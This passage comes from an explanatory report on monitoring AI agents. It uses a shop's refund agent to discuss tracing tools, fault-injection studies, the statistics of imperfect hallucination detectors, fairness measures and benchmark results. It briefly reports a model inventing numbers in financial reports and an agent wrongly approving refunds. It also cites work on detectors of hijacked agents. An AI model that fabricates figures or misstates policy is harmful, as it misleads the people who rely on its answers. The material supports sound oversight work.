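| ReDel | Messages and relationships among agents, and token use | The handoff, if a second agent approved refunds |
| ProMCP | Tokens and delays at each stage of an MCP call | Where a slow call to the payment company lost time |
| A shared gateway for delegated actions | Who delegated an action, and with what authority | Whether the agent had permission to pay cards |

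Most of the 16 approaches capture data from inside the agent's own software. The survey lists four that capture it from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system, and only two that combine outside capture with much detail from inside. Wang and colleagues also find that records of single steps are usually good, but records of how steps connect across agents and services are patchy. This gap exists even in research systems that did not have to fit into an existing monitoring stack.

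The survey also lists 20 open-source tools. About half mainly record runs, and the rest organise or analyse the records afterwards. The tools that organise records have not settled on a common format, so a company that combines several may have to write converters between them. (The list leaves out closed commercial products, so it covers only part of what a buyer would find.)

### Tests of joined and incomplete records

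Besides the staged attack, Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight, which links model traffic to operating-system events, on two cases of wasted work. In one, a research agent called a search tool with the wrong arguments, received an error and kept repeating the same call. AgentSight flagged the unusual use of resources, and a second language model identified the loop. An ordinary application trace would probably have exposed the loop too, because it would contain the repeated errors.

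The other case is a better example of a cause that crosses the boundary. Six coding agents worked on the same project and produced 3,153 events after AgentSight had linked them. Some agents were slow because they were competing for locked files. An application trace would show only the slow step and a system monitor only the locked file, but the joined record connects the two. But Zheng and colleagues didn't give the same runs to separate tools, so we can't tell from these cases how many faults those tools would have missed.

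Joining the records doesn't seem to slow agents much. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, timed AgentSight on three similar coding tasks, with five runs of each. It added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% to the running time, an average of 2.9%, which matches the average Zheng and colleagues reported.

AgentSight relies on descent and timing, so if an agent writes a scheduled job and an unrelated system process runs it an hour later, AgentSight can't connect the result to the agent. Bao and colleagues attach a label to each file an agent writes, and the label passes to any program that later opens the file. Their tool slowed the same tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. In two staged security cases, it traced delayed effects back to the model exchange that caused them. They have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to spread when they should. They infer from AgentSight's design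 that it would fail on these cases, and leave a direct comparison to future work.

Planting faults in a system is a good way to learn what a trace reveals, because the experimenter knows where each fault is. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that does this for teams of agents. It wraps an existing system, records its model calls, tool calls and messages as OpenTelemetry spans, and can delay a message, drop it, cut it short or return a malformed result. The affected span stays in its usual place in the trace and is marked with the fault, so an engineer can compare a normal run with a faulty one.

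The experiment tested two systems on 30 programming tasks. One was a simple demonstration with two agents, and the other was ChatDev, in which several agents design, write and test software. Each task ran five times without a fault, five times with a one-second delay to a model call, and five times with the same delay to a message between agents.

| System | Where the one-second delay fell | Mean extra time | Median extra time |
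|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Model call | 1.05 s | 1.04 s |
| Demonstration | Message between agents | 1.30 s | 1.39 s |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 s | 13.9 s |
| ChatDev | Message between agents | 59.2 s | 6.6 s |

Seyedghorban and colleagues take the ChatDev figures as a sign that a small delay can cascade through many later steps. They may be right, but the means are several times the medians, so a few very long runs must cause much of the effect. One delay is also worse by the mean and the other by the median. ChatDev's agents can take a different path each time they do a task, and the paper gives no spread for the fault-free runs, so some of the extra time may be ordinary variation.

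The test provides little evidence about wrong outputs. The framework can inject malformed replies, but the experiment injected only delays, which general monitoring tools already measure well. Engineers also have to compare the traces themselves because the framework doesn't yet automate this.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, planted wrong decisions instead. In 216 of their 312 traces, an early step selects a valid but wrong record, later steps process it correctly, and a final check reports the mismatch. Five language models then tried to diagnose the runs. Given only basic fields that fit the OpenTelemetry or OpenInference conventions, without the content of the decisions, the models recognised failures almost perfectly, with an F1 of at least 99.5%. But they identified the step where the fault began at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 34% to 97% with the full trace.

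A tool that records only such fields could therefore raise a correct alert but give an engineer almost no way to find the cause. Real stacks may be worse at raising alerts, because these traces included a final check against the right answer, and the shop has no such check for its refunds.

Zhu and Pu also removed one kind of information at a time, and the results complicate the case against layering. The models still found the origin in 56% to 100% of cases without the links between steps, but never without the content of the decision. This is a reason to add a tool that records that content, even if it connects poorly to the others. In a separate test on 220 failed runs, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that fuller traces raised accuracy at naming the faulty step from 17% to 30%. In Zhu and Pu's test, however, the models still had every step in order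 in a single list, which an engineer with two separate tools would first have to assemble.

None of these tests compares how many failures a layered stack and a unified one catch, so the claim that layering is risky rests on how the tools work and on what people say in surveys. Researchers could test it directly by planting 100 faults in an agent, giving one group of engineers two separate tools and another group the same data in joined form, and counting the faults each group finds and the hours it spends. The faults should include some that cross the boundary between the tools and some that don't, since the result probably differs between the two kinds.

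### The case for adding a specialist tool anyway

Many errors are visible only to someone who can read what the agent read and wrote. Torsten Volk, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget about a model that filled gaps in financial reports with invented numbers, which executives then used for investment decisions. As with the $129 refund, timings and error counts would not have revealed the problem.

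A company that has no AI tool often has to choose between a poorly connected one and none. The poorly connected tool is usually better, provided that it doesn't disable an older tool and that someone has time to read its results. A shop that waited until it had unified its whole stack would keep missing misread policies that an AI tool could find without any links to the older tools.

A shared protocol can add many of the links between tools later. Langfuse documents a setup in which one OpenTelemetry hub sends data to both Langfuse and a general monitoring tool, so the same trace identifier connects the web request to the model's reply. The organization then has to agree on one sampling policy, choose filters that don't remove parent spans, and decide which tools may hold customers' messages. This takes some engineering time, but much less than replacing every tool. A shared protocol won't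 solve every problem because, as Wang and colleagues point out, records with the same structure can still differ in meaning.

Buying everything from one vendor could avoid much of this work, but it makes the shop dependent on that vendor. If the price doubles, the shop can take its OpenTelemetry instrumentation elsewhere, but it may have to rebuild its dashboards, alert rules and judge instructions. An outage at the vendor could also leave the shop without any monitoring. Separate tools can expose each other's mistakes. For example, if one tool counts every token twice, the shop can tell from a second tool's count that something is wrong, rather than assuming that its agent is expensive.

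### A market that is consolidating

Large software companies have been buying AI monitoring firms. Cisco, which owns Splunk, agreed to buy Galileo, whose products evaluate models' outputs, block unwanted actions and monitor agents in use. Cisco presented the purchase as a way to give teams "a single platform" covering everything from the first prompt to live monitoring. Splunk has since confirmed that the deal closed and now sells the product as Splunk Agent Observability. TechTarget also reports that ServiceNow, which sells software for managing internal workflows, bought Traceloop, the company behind the OpenLLMetry conventions, and that the data-storage company Snowflake bought the monitoring firm Observe.

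These deals reduce the number of independent vendors, but they won't necessarily simplify a customer's stack. A company that used Splunk for its servers and Traceloop for its agent had two suppliers before the acquisitions and still has two, both now much larger. The buyers also come from different parts of the software business, so one could attach AI monitoring to IT operations, another to workflow software and a third to the data warehouse.

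Even tools from a single supplier may not work together. Steve Koelpin, who leads AI observability engineering at a Fortune 50 company, asked whether Galileo would become part of Splunk's normal workflow or "another pane of glass nobody wants to manage". A buyer can test the integration during a trial by opening a refund that the AI tool has scored as wrong and trying to get from there to the web request and payment behind it. If staff have to copy an identifier from one screen to another, or can't find the payment at all, the tools' records are still separate.

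## What can be inferred from an imperfect check

A detector that scores every reply from the refund agent will get some wrong, but the shop can still learn a good deal from its verdicts if it knows roughly how often they are wrong. Doctors face the same problem with screening tests, and the mathematics for handling it is older than language models.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the agent gives 10,000 answers, and 2% of them contain a hallucination, meaning here a claim that the shop's policy doesn't support. The detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 160 of the 200 hallucinated answers and 980 of the 9,800 sound ones. The shop gets 1,140 alarms, of which only 160, or 14%, are right. In general:

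precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

There are 49 sound answers for every hallucinated one, so a tenth of the sound answers is far more than four-fifths of the hallucinated ones. Changing one number at a time shows roughly which matters most.

| Case | Alarms | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 1,140 | 160 | 14% |
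| Recall rises to 100% | 1,180 | 200 | 17% |
| False positive rate falls to 1% | 258 | 160 | 62% |
| Base rate rises to 10% | 1,700 | 800 | 47% |

Reducing false alarms makes a check's flags much more reliable, while even perfect recall barely improves them. Axelsson (2000) reached the same conclusion about software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

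Test sets tend to hide the problem because they contain far more errors than live traffic does. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that look for hallucinated citations in papers. About 54% of the entries in their main test set were hallucinated, and at that rate roughly 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags were right. At a base rate of 2%, which they consider realistic for conference submissions, only about 16% of its flags would be right, and no other independent tool would do better.

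AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.88 that raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. The choice of harmless runs mattered as much as the base rate, since several detectors flagged difficult ones more often than ordinary ones. A buyer should ask a vendor for recall and the false positive rate, preferably on traffic like the buyer's own, and use them to calculate precision.

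A check with 14% precision can still be useful. Employees who read the 1,140 flagged answers find 160 hallucinations, compared with about 23 if they read 1,140 answers at random. At two minutes per answer, reading the flagged answers takes 38 hours, or about 14 minutes per hallucination found. That is worth the time if each hallucination costs the shop $129. Blocking every flagged answer automatically would be harder to justify, because it would hold up 980 customers whose answers were fine.

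The shop can also raise the base rate by checking fewer answers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions for this reason. If 10% of the agent's answers about returns after day 30 are wrong, precision on those answers is 47%, though this assumes that the detector works as well on them as on easier ones, which it may not.

Another option is to send the 1,140 flagged answers to a second detector. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, 128 true alarms and 98 false ones remain, a precision of 57%. But the second detector adds little if it misreads the policy in the same way as the first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that asking an LLM judge repeatedly also adds little when its errors are correlated.

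### Recovering the true error rate

The shop may want to know how common hallucinations are without identifying each one. The raw alarm rate of 11.4% is a poor answer, since the true rate is 2%. However, the alarm rate follows from the true rate in a known way:

alarm rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of sound answers that the detector passes, here 90%. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for screening tests in 1978:

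true rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the shop's numbers, this is (0.114 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.70, or 2%. The correction is perfect because the example assumes the shop knows both accuracy figures exactly.

A small mistake in the specificity changes the estimate a lot. If the specificity is really 89%, the same alarm rate implies a true rate of about 0.6%. If it is 88%, the formula gives −0.9%, which is impossible and means that some input is wrong. A mistake in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less when errors are rare. With a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80%, the estimate rises only to 2.3%.

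The shop has to estimate specificity from answers that people have labelled. With 500 sound answers, a specificity of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, which becomes nearly four points in the corrected rate. The shop would then report that between 0% and 6% of answers contain a hallucination. If employees instead labelled 500 randomly drawn answers without using the detector, the margin of error on the hallucination rate would be about 1.2 points.

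Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited automatic scores and a large human sample. If a detector's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction is not better at any error rate unless both exceed about 85%. When both are 95%, the correction is better only if the true error rate is between about 6% and 94%. At a true error rate of 2%, the detector would need to classify about 98% of both correct and incorrect answers correctly for the correction to be better.

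The correction is more attractive when the shop already has the labels. The shop can measure the detector's sensitivity and specificity once on a labelled test set and reuse the figures every month, even if the agent's error rate changes, because the formula doesn't require errors to be equally common in the test set and in live traffic. The formula does assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption when it used estimates from 164 labelled pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers to correct the results for 65,704 pairs.

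That assumption can fail without warning when the detector is a hosted model. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same citations in May and September 2026, and its false positive rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. Suppose the shop had used this model as its detector, with a constant recall of 91%, and kept using the May false positive rate. In September it would have estimated a true hallucination rate of 2% as almost 12%. The shop should regularly rerun its detector on the labelled answers, which requires no new human labels.

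Comparisons between two agents are riskier still. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J, and the smaller it is, the more error any mismatch in the accuracy figures causes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw scores put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting both models with a single set of accuracy figures put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. If the shop replaces its agent's model, it should measure the detector's accuracy separately on the new model's answers.

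### Combining human labels with automatic scores

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human sample to correct a large number of automatic scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for science, where an accurate measurement is often expensive and a prediction cheap. For an error rate, the estimate is:

error rate in the human sample + w × (alarm rate in all answers − alarm rate in the sample)

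The original method sets the weight w to 1. Suppose employees label 500 random answers and find 11 hallucinations, or 2.2%. The detector flags 60 of the same 500, or 12%, compared with 11.4% of all answers. The sample evidently contains slightly more suspicious answers than usual, so the method lowers the estimate to 2.2% + (11.4% − 12%) = 1.6%.

The shop doesn't need to know the detector's sensitivity or specificity, because the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, however bad the detector is. But the estimate can still be imprecise. With this detector and w = 1, the margin of error is about 2.7 points, compared with 1.2 points from the human labels alone, because the detector's many false alarms add more noise than information.

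*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by choosing the weight from the data. The best weight here is about 0.13, which gives an estimate of 2.1%. With 500 human labels, this estimate is about as precise as one from 550 labels without the detector. If the detector had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the same 500 labels would give the precision of about 1,100. As the detector gets worse, the best weight approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

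The shop can use the original detector to decide which answers people should read. Suppose employees label 200 flagged answers and find 28 hallucinations, then label 300 unflagged ones and find one. Scaling up these rates gives about 160 hallucinations among the 1,140 flagged answers and about 30 among the 8,860 unflagged ones, or 1.9% of all answers. At the true rates in this example, splitting the 500 labels this way gives an estimate about as precise as labelling 1,000 random answers. The estimate for unflagged answers is fragile, though, because finding one more hallucination in that sample would have raised the overall rate to 2.2%.

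Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed choose cases for review in a similar way. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several automatic checkers with different costs. Its method sends people more of the cases where the checkers leave the most uncertainty.

Prediction-powered inference in its basic form needs a random sample of the live traffic, and an old test set can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the shop uses a test set in which half the answers are hallucinated. The detector flags 45% of them, and with w = 1 the estimate for live traffic becomes 50% + (11.4% − 45%) = 16.4%, about eight times the true rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimator would still give 2%, because the detector's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the test set and on live traffic. A team that can label fresh answers each month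 should generally prefer prediction-powered inference. A team with only an old test set has to use Rogan-Gladen and assume that the detector's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

### How many cases a comparison takes

Suppose the agent gives wrong decisions to 5% of customers who write fluent English and 7% of those who don't. To detect the difference, the shop needs to label roughly this many cases in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates:

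n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no difference. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, at 80%. For rates of 5% and 7%, the result is 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 cases in each group. At two minutes per case, labelling both groups takes about 147 hours.

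| Error rates | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,100 |

The same calculation applies when comparing an agent before and after an update. A team that labels 300 cases from each month would detect a rise from 5% to 7% only about 18% of the time, so "no significant change" would be weak evidence that nothing had changed. But 300 cases are more than enough to detect a jump to 15%, so small samples are still useful for guarding against serious failures.

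Using the detector's verdicts instead of human labels makes it easier to get thousands of cases, but it also increases the number needed. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, error rates of 5% and 7% produce alarm rates of 13.5% and 14.9%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.4, and the shop needs about 9,700 cases per group to detect it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat predictions as true labels underestimate the sample they need.

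Automatic scoring costs little, so the shop may have no trouble scoring 9,700 cases. A more serious problem is that the detector's false positive rate may differ between the groups. If it is 10% for fluent writers and 12% for the others, the alarm rates differ by 1.9 points even when the agent makes mistakes equally often in both groups. More data would only make the shop more confident in a false conclusion. The shop needs human labels from each group to rule this out.

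Repeated comparisons also produce false alarms. A team that runs 12 independent comparisons a year at the 5% level has a 46% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference when nothing has changed. The team could reduce this risk by using a stricter threshold for each test or by retesting any apparent change on a fresh sample.

### Learning from correct examples alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that in a certain idealised setting, a detector usually can't be trained to work from a large collection of correct answers without labelled errors. They define a hallucination as a false statement, whatever the sources say.

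The theoretical setup is a list of possible worlds, finite or countably infinite, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of these worlds is the real one, but the detector doesn't know which. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. At each step it can also look up whether a statement is true in a given world on the list and whether the language model could produce it. Then it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on, however late.

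Karbasi and colleagues show that such a detector exists for a list of worlds exactly when some method can identify the real world from the same true statements. Dana Angluin characterised the lists that allow this in 1980, and few interesting lists meet her conditions.

Refunds are a simple example of a list that doesn't. Suppose the possible policies are "card refunds until day 1", "until day 2" and so on, plus "card refunds on any day". The agent approves card refunds on any day, and the detector receives only examples of correct approvals. An opponent chooses the order of the examples and starts by repeating day 1. If day 1 is really the limit, the agent's approvals after that day are mistakes, so a successful detector must eventually raise an alarm. The opponent then adds day 2 and repeats it until the detector raises another alarm, then day 3, and so on forever. Every day eventually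 appears, so the examples fit the policy with no limit, under which the agent is always right. But the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms, so it fails.

The difficulty is that correct approvals never rule out a more generous policy. A single labelled error, such as "card refund on day 31: wrong", does. Karbasi and colleagues prove that if the detector receives every possible statement with a label of true or false, it can succeed for every such list of worlds. It simply raises an alarm once it finds a statement labelled false that the model could produce. (Their own illustration of the impossibility, in which each world contains the multiples of one number, doesn't work. A detector can eventually find that number as the greatest common divisor of the examples.)

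The main lesson for a monitoring team is to keep wrong answers and label them as wrong, instead of storing only good answers as examples. The theorems don't establish how many labelled errors are enough. The positive result assumes that every possible statement is labelled, which no team will ever achieve, and that every label is correct.

The impossibility result also applies only to a detector that must eventually determine, without fail, whether a model ever produces a false statement. The shop wants to know whether a particular reply is wrong, or whether more than 2% of replies are, and it can tolerate some mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open the related question of whether a detector could learn that hallucinations exceed some threshold. The shop also has its policy, which states that card refunds end on day 30. A detector given that policy has information that the detector in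 the proof lacks.

### When fairness measures conflict

The shop's credit agent, which decides who may pay in instalments, raises another kind of limit. Suppose it flags applicants as likely to miss payments. The shop might consider the agent fair if a flag is equally likely to be right in every group, or if reliable payers are equally likely to be flagged in every group. Both standards seem reasonable, but the agent usually can't meet both while also catching the same share of non-payers in each group.

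Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives this from an equation that holds for any yes-or-no check, where p is the base rate in a group:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If precision and recall are equal in two groups but p differs, the false positive rates must also differ. For example, groups A and B might each have 1,000 applicants, with 200 future non-payers in A and 100 in B. The agent catches 80% of the non-payers in each group.

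| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-payers flagged | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| With equal precision: reliable payers flagged | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 900 (9%) |
| Resulting precision | 50% | 50% |
| With equal false positive rates: reliable payers flagged | 160 of 800 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Resulting precision | 50% | 31% |

When flags are equally precise in both groups, a reliable payer in group A is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. The shop can remove that gap by flagging 100 more reliable payers in group B, but then a flag in group B is less likely to be correct than one in group A.

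The equation helps explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

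Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. Their first condition is that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% should be positive cases, and likewise for every other score. The second and third are that the average score should be the same in both groups for positive cases and for negative cases. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Allowing a small tolerance doesn't remove the conflict, because all three can nearly hold only if one of those special cases nearly holds.

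A team that monitors the credit agent should therefore choose its main fairness measure before it sees the results. Otherwise someone can nearly always find one measure that makes the agent look fair and another that makes it look biased. False positive rates seem the better choice if the main worry is that reliable customers are refused credit, although the shop will also care about precision because it loses business with every wrong refusal.

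The theorem doesn't explain every gap. If the agent had both lower precision and lower recall in group B, different base rates alone would not force that result, and the team should look for a cause such as missing data. The base rates may also be misleading. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest, and arrests depend partly on where the police look.

The conflict is also less of a problem for the refund agent. The policy and the delivery date usually determine whether a refund is due, whereas nobody can know for certain today who will miss a payment next year. Perfect refund decisions are therefore possible in principle, and they would remove the conflict between the measures. If the agent wrongly rejects more valid requests from people who write poor English, the shop can reduce that gap by fixing the mistakes.

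## Tests of hallucination detectors

The detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate was only an example. In published tests, real detectors range from almost perfect to no better than chance, and the test data affects the result at least as much as the method does. A vendor can therefore quote an honest accuracy figure that is of little use to a buyer.

### How the detectors work

One approach is to split an answer into claims and check each against the source text. The checker is usually a fairly small natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one text entails another. The refund agent's reply contains two claims: that the policy allows card refunds within 60 days, and that the money is on its way. Suppose the checker gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of six detectors, subtracts the average probability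 from 1, so the reply would get a hallucination score of 0.50. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) scores an answer by its least supported sentence, which would give 0.95 if each claim had its own sentence. Sinha's rule suits the shop better, because one false claim among nine true ones would barely change an average. The checker also needs the payment record, since the policy alone doesn't support the claim that the money is on its way.

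A cheaper method compares whole texts. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The detector then calculates:

hallucination score = 1 − highest cosine similarity between the answer and any source document

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The refund case shows its weakness, since "card refunds within 30 days" and "card refunds within 60 days" differ by a single number and their vectors will probably be very close.

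Semantic entropy works without the source text. It relies on the idea that a model that is unsure of an answer will give different answers when asked again. The detector sends the same prompt several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how spread out the groups are. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is:

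H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose the shop repeats the agent's deciding call ten times, and six answers offer store credit, three a card refund and one nothing. The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. But it would also be 0 if the model misread the policy in the same way every time, and the detector would pass the mistake. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* accordingly describes semantic entropy as a detector of only some hallucinations, known as confabulations. (The shop should repeat only the model call, because rerunning the whole agent could pay the customer ten times.)

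Semantic entropy has several versions. *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights each answer by how likely the model was to produce it, which requires probabilities that some model providers don't supply. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) checks one claim at a time by drawing 25 answers and sorting them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. SelfCheckGPT, a related method, also draws several answers but measures how well they agree with the original one. A simpler entropy can be computed from the token probabilities of a single run, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this measures uncertainty about the words, while semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the meaning.

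A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, the numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a token. It learns from labelled examples which patterns go with unsupported text. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) attaches a probe to a middle layer. The probe gives each token a probability of being hallucinated, and the highest of these is the score for the whole answer. A company that rents a closed model can't read its internal states, but it can pass the finished text through an open model and read that model's states, as Ridder and colleagues did in their comparisons.

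The last method is an LLM judge. Without the source text, it has to rely on its own knowledge.

| Method | Needs the source text? | Repeated calls to the agent's model? | Access to a model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | Yes | No | No |
| Embedding comparison | Yes | No | No |
| Semantic entropy | No | Yes, 5 to 25 in these tests | Only token probabilities, in some versions |
| Probe | Yes, in the prompt, to judge support | No | Yes, to the agent's model or an open substitute |
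| LLM judge | Yes, to judge support | No, but a call to the judge | No |

### Errors made to order

Researchers need many wrong answers to test a detector, and the quickest way to get them is to ask a model to write some. HaluEval, a widely used test set, contains errors that GPT-3.5 produced on request. RAGTruth and part of a set called Dolly instead contain errors that models made while trying to answer correctly. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, added a fourth set, TRIVIA+, with 3,224 answers from three models and much longer source texts, and ran five kinds of detector on all four sets. In every set, the model answered from documents, and a hallucination was a claim that the documents didn't support.

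| Detector (F1) | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| The judge with three worked examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| The judge with an automatically improved prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on each set | 0.996 | 0.671 | – | 0.663 |
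| Flagging every answer | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The trained detector's 0.996 on HaluEval is the most suspicious number in the table. The same method reached only about 0.67 on natural errors, so on HaluEval it had probably learned to recognize deliberately wrong answers rather than to compare answers with their sources. When Chen and colleagues plotted embeddings of the answers, HaluEval's errors formed a visibly separate cluster, while natural errors were mixed in with the correct answers.

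Scores differ between the sets partly because F1 depends on the base rate. Half of HaluEval's answers are wrong, compared with about 18% in the RAGTruth test. The last row, calculated from the base rates, shows the F1 of a detector that flags every answer. SelfCheckGPT scores barely above this baseline on RAGTruth, and no detector beats the baseline by more than about 0.07 on Dolly.

The plain judge did about as well as detectors that learned from labelled examples, so it is a reasonable first choice. But its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 20% of the sound answers in RAGTruth and 29% of those in TRIVIA+. If the refund agent hallucinated in 2% of its answers and the judge performed as it did on TRIVIA+, only about one in 18 flags would be correct. Staff who rely on such a judge would have little reason to be as confident as the 58% in Splunk's survey.

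TRIVIA+ has source texts of up to 94,000 characters, and every detector did worse on sources longer than 5,000 characters (roughly two pages) than on sources under 1,000. F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.62 for the plain judge and by up to 0.23 for the others. This may be the most worrying result in the study, because agents often read far more than two pages in a run.

TRIVIA+ isn't a sample of ordinary traffic either, because Chen and colleagues kept questions on which the largest model's answer shared few words with the expected one, in order to find more errors. They found that AUROC varied by at most 0.05 with the amount of word overlap, so this selection probably raised the share of errors without making them much easier or harder to detect.

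### Similar words, different facts

Sinha tested whether embedding comparison can detect hallucinations usefully when it must catch 95% of them. Sinha set the threshold by conformal prediction, which involves scoring a set of known hallucinations, say 600, sorting the scores and putting the threshold near the 30th lowest. About 95% of the known hallucinations then score above it, and there is a statistical guarantee that about 95% of new ones will too, if they are of the same kind. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a detector can satisfy it by flagging everything.

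The main detector combined embeddings, NLI and a comparison of individual words. On a set whose wrong answers came from other questions, as if an answer about sofa deliveries were checked against the policy on headphones, it caught 96% of the errors with no false alarms. On HaluEval it caught 95% of the errors but also flagged 100% of the correct answers. The false positive rate was 88% on RAGTruth and 50% on a set of biographies written by GPT-3, although at most about 19 of those biographies were accurate enough for a flag to count as a false alarm.

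Even when the detector had to catch only 80% of HaluEval's errors, it flagged 90% of the correct answers. Flagging 80% of all answers at random would have caught about as many errors and flagged fewer correct answers. Newer and larger embedding models failed in the same way at the 95% target, so an upgrade is unlikely to make the method work for the shop.

The evidence against NLI is weaker, even though Sinha lists it among the methods that fail. An ensemble of two NLI models had a false positive rate of 57%, and Ridder and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.78 for another NLI detector on HaluEval. These results are compatible. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.78 would have to flag about 70% of correct answers to catch 95% of the errors. NLI checkers therefore seem to provide some information, but too little for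 users who want to catch almost every error.

An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, flagged only 7% of HaluEval's correct answers, and Sinha concludes that reasoning can solve a task that similarity can't. But the judge caught just 67% of the errors, and Sinha tested it only on HaluEval. Sinha calls HaluEval's errors "real" because ChatGPT wrote them, while Chen and colleagues class them as artificial because ChatGPT was asked to write them. The 88% on RAGTruth is therefore better evidence of how embedding methods handle a live agent's errors.

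### When a model repeats its mistake

Cherif's *HalluScan* tests six detectors on questions that models answered mostly from memory, and it counts false answers as hallucinations. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from each of three sets, for 600 answers in total. The best detector had the model rate its own claims from 1 to 10, and reached an AUROC of 0.69. Measuring agreement among five sampled answers gave 0.64, NLI 0.58, semantic entropy 0.53 and an LLM judge 0.51. Checking claims against retrieved evidence came last at 0.45.

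Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.53 would have been 0.47 if Cherif had not reversed its raw scores, which were slightly higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A shop couldn't make this correction unless it already had labels. Cherif's explanation is that the models tended to repeat the same popular misconception when they were wrong, but phrased correct answers in more varied ways. One of the three sets, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people commonly get wrong, so it is an especially hard test for a method that treats agreement as a sign of truth.

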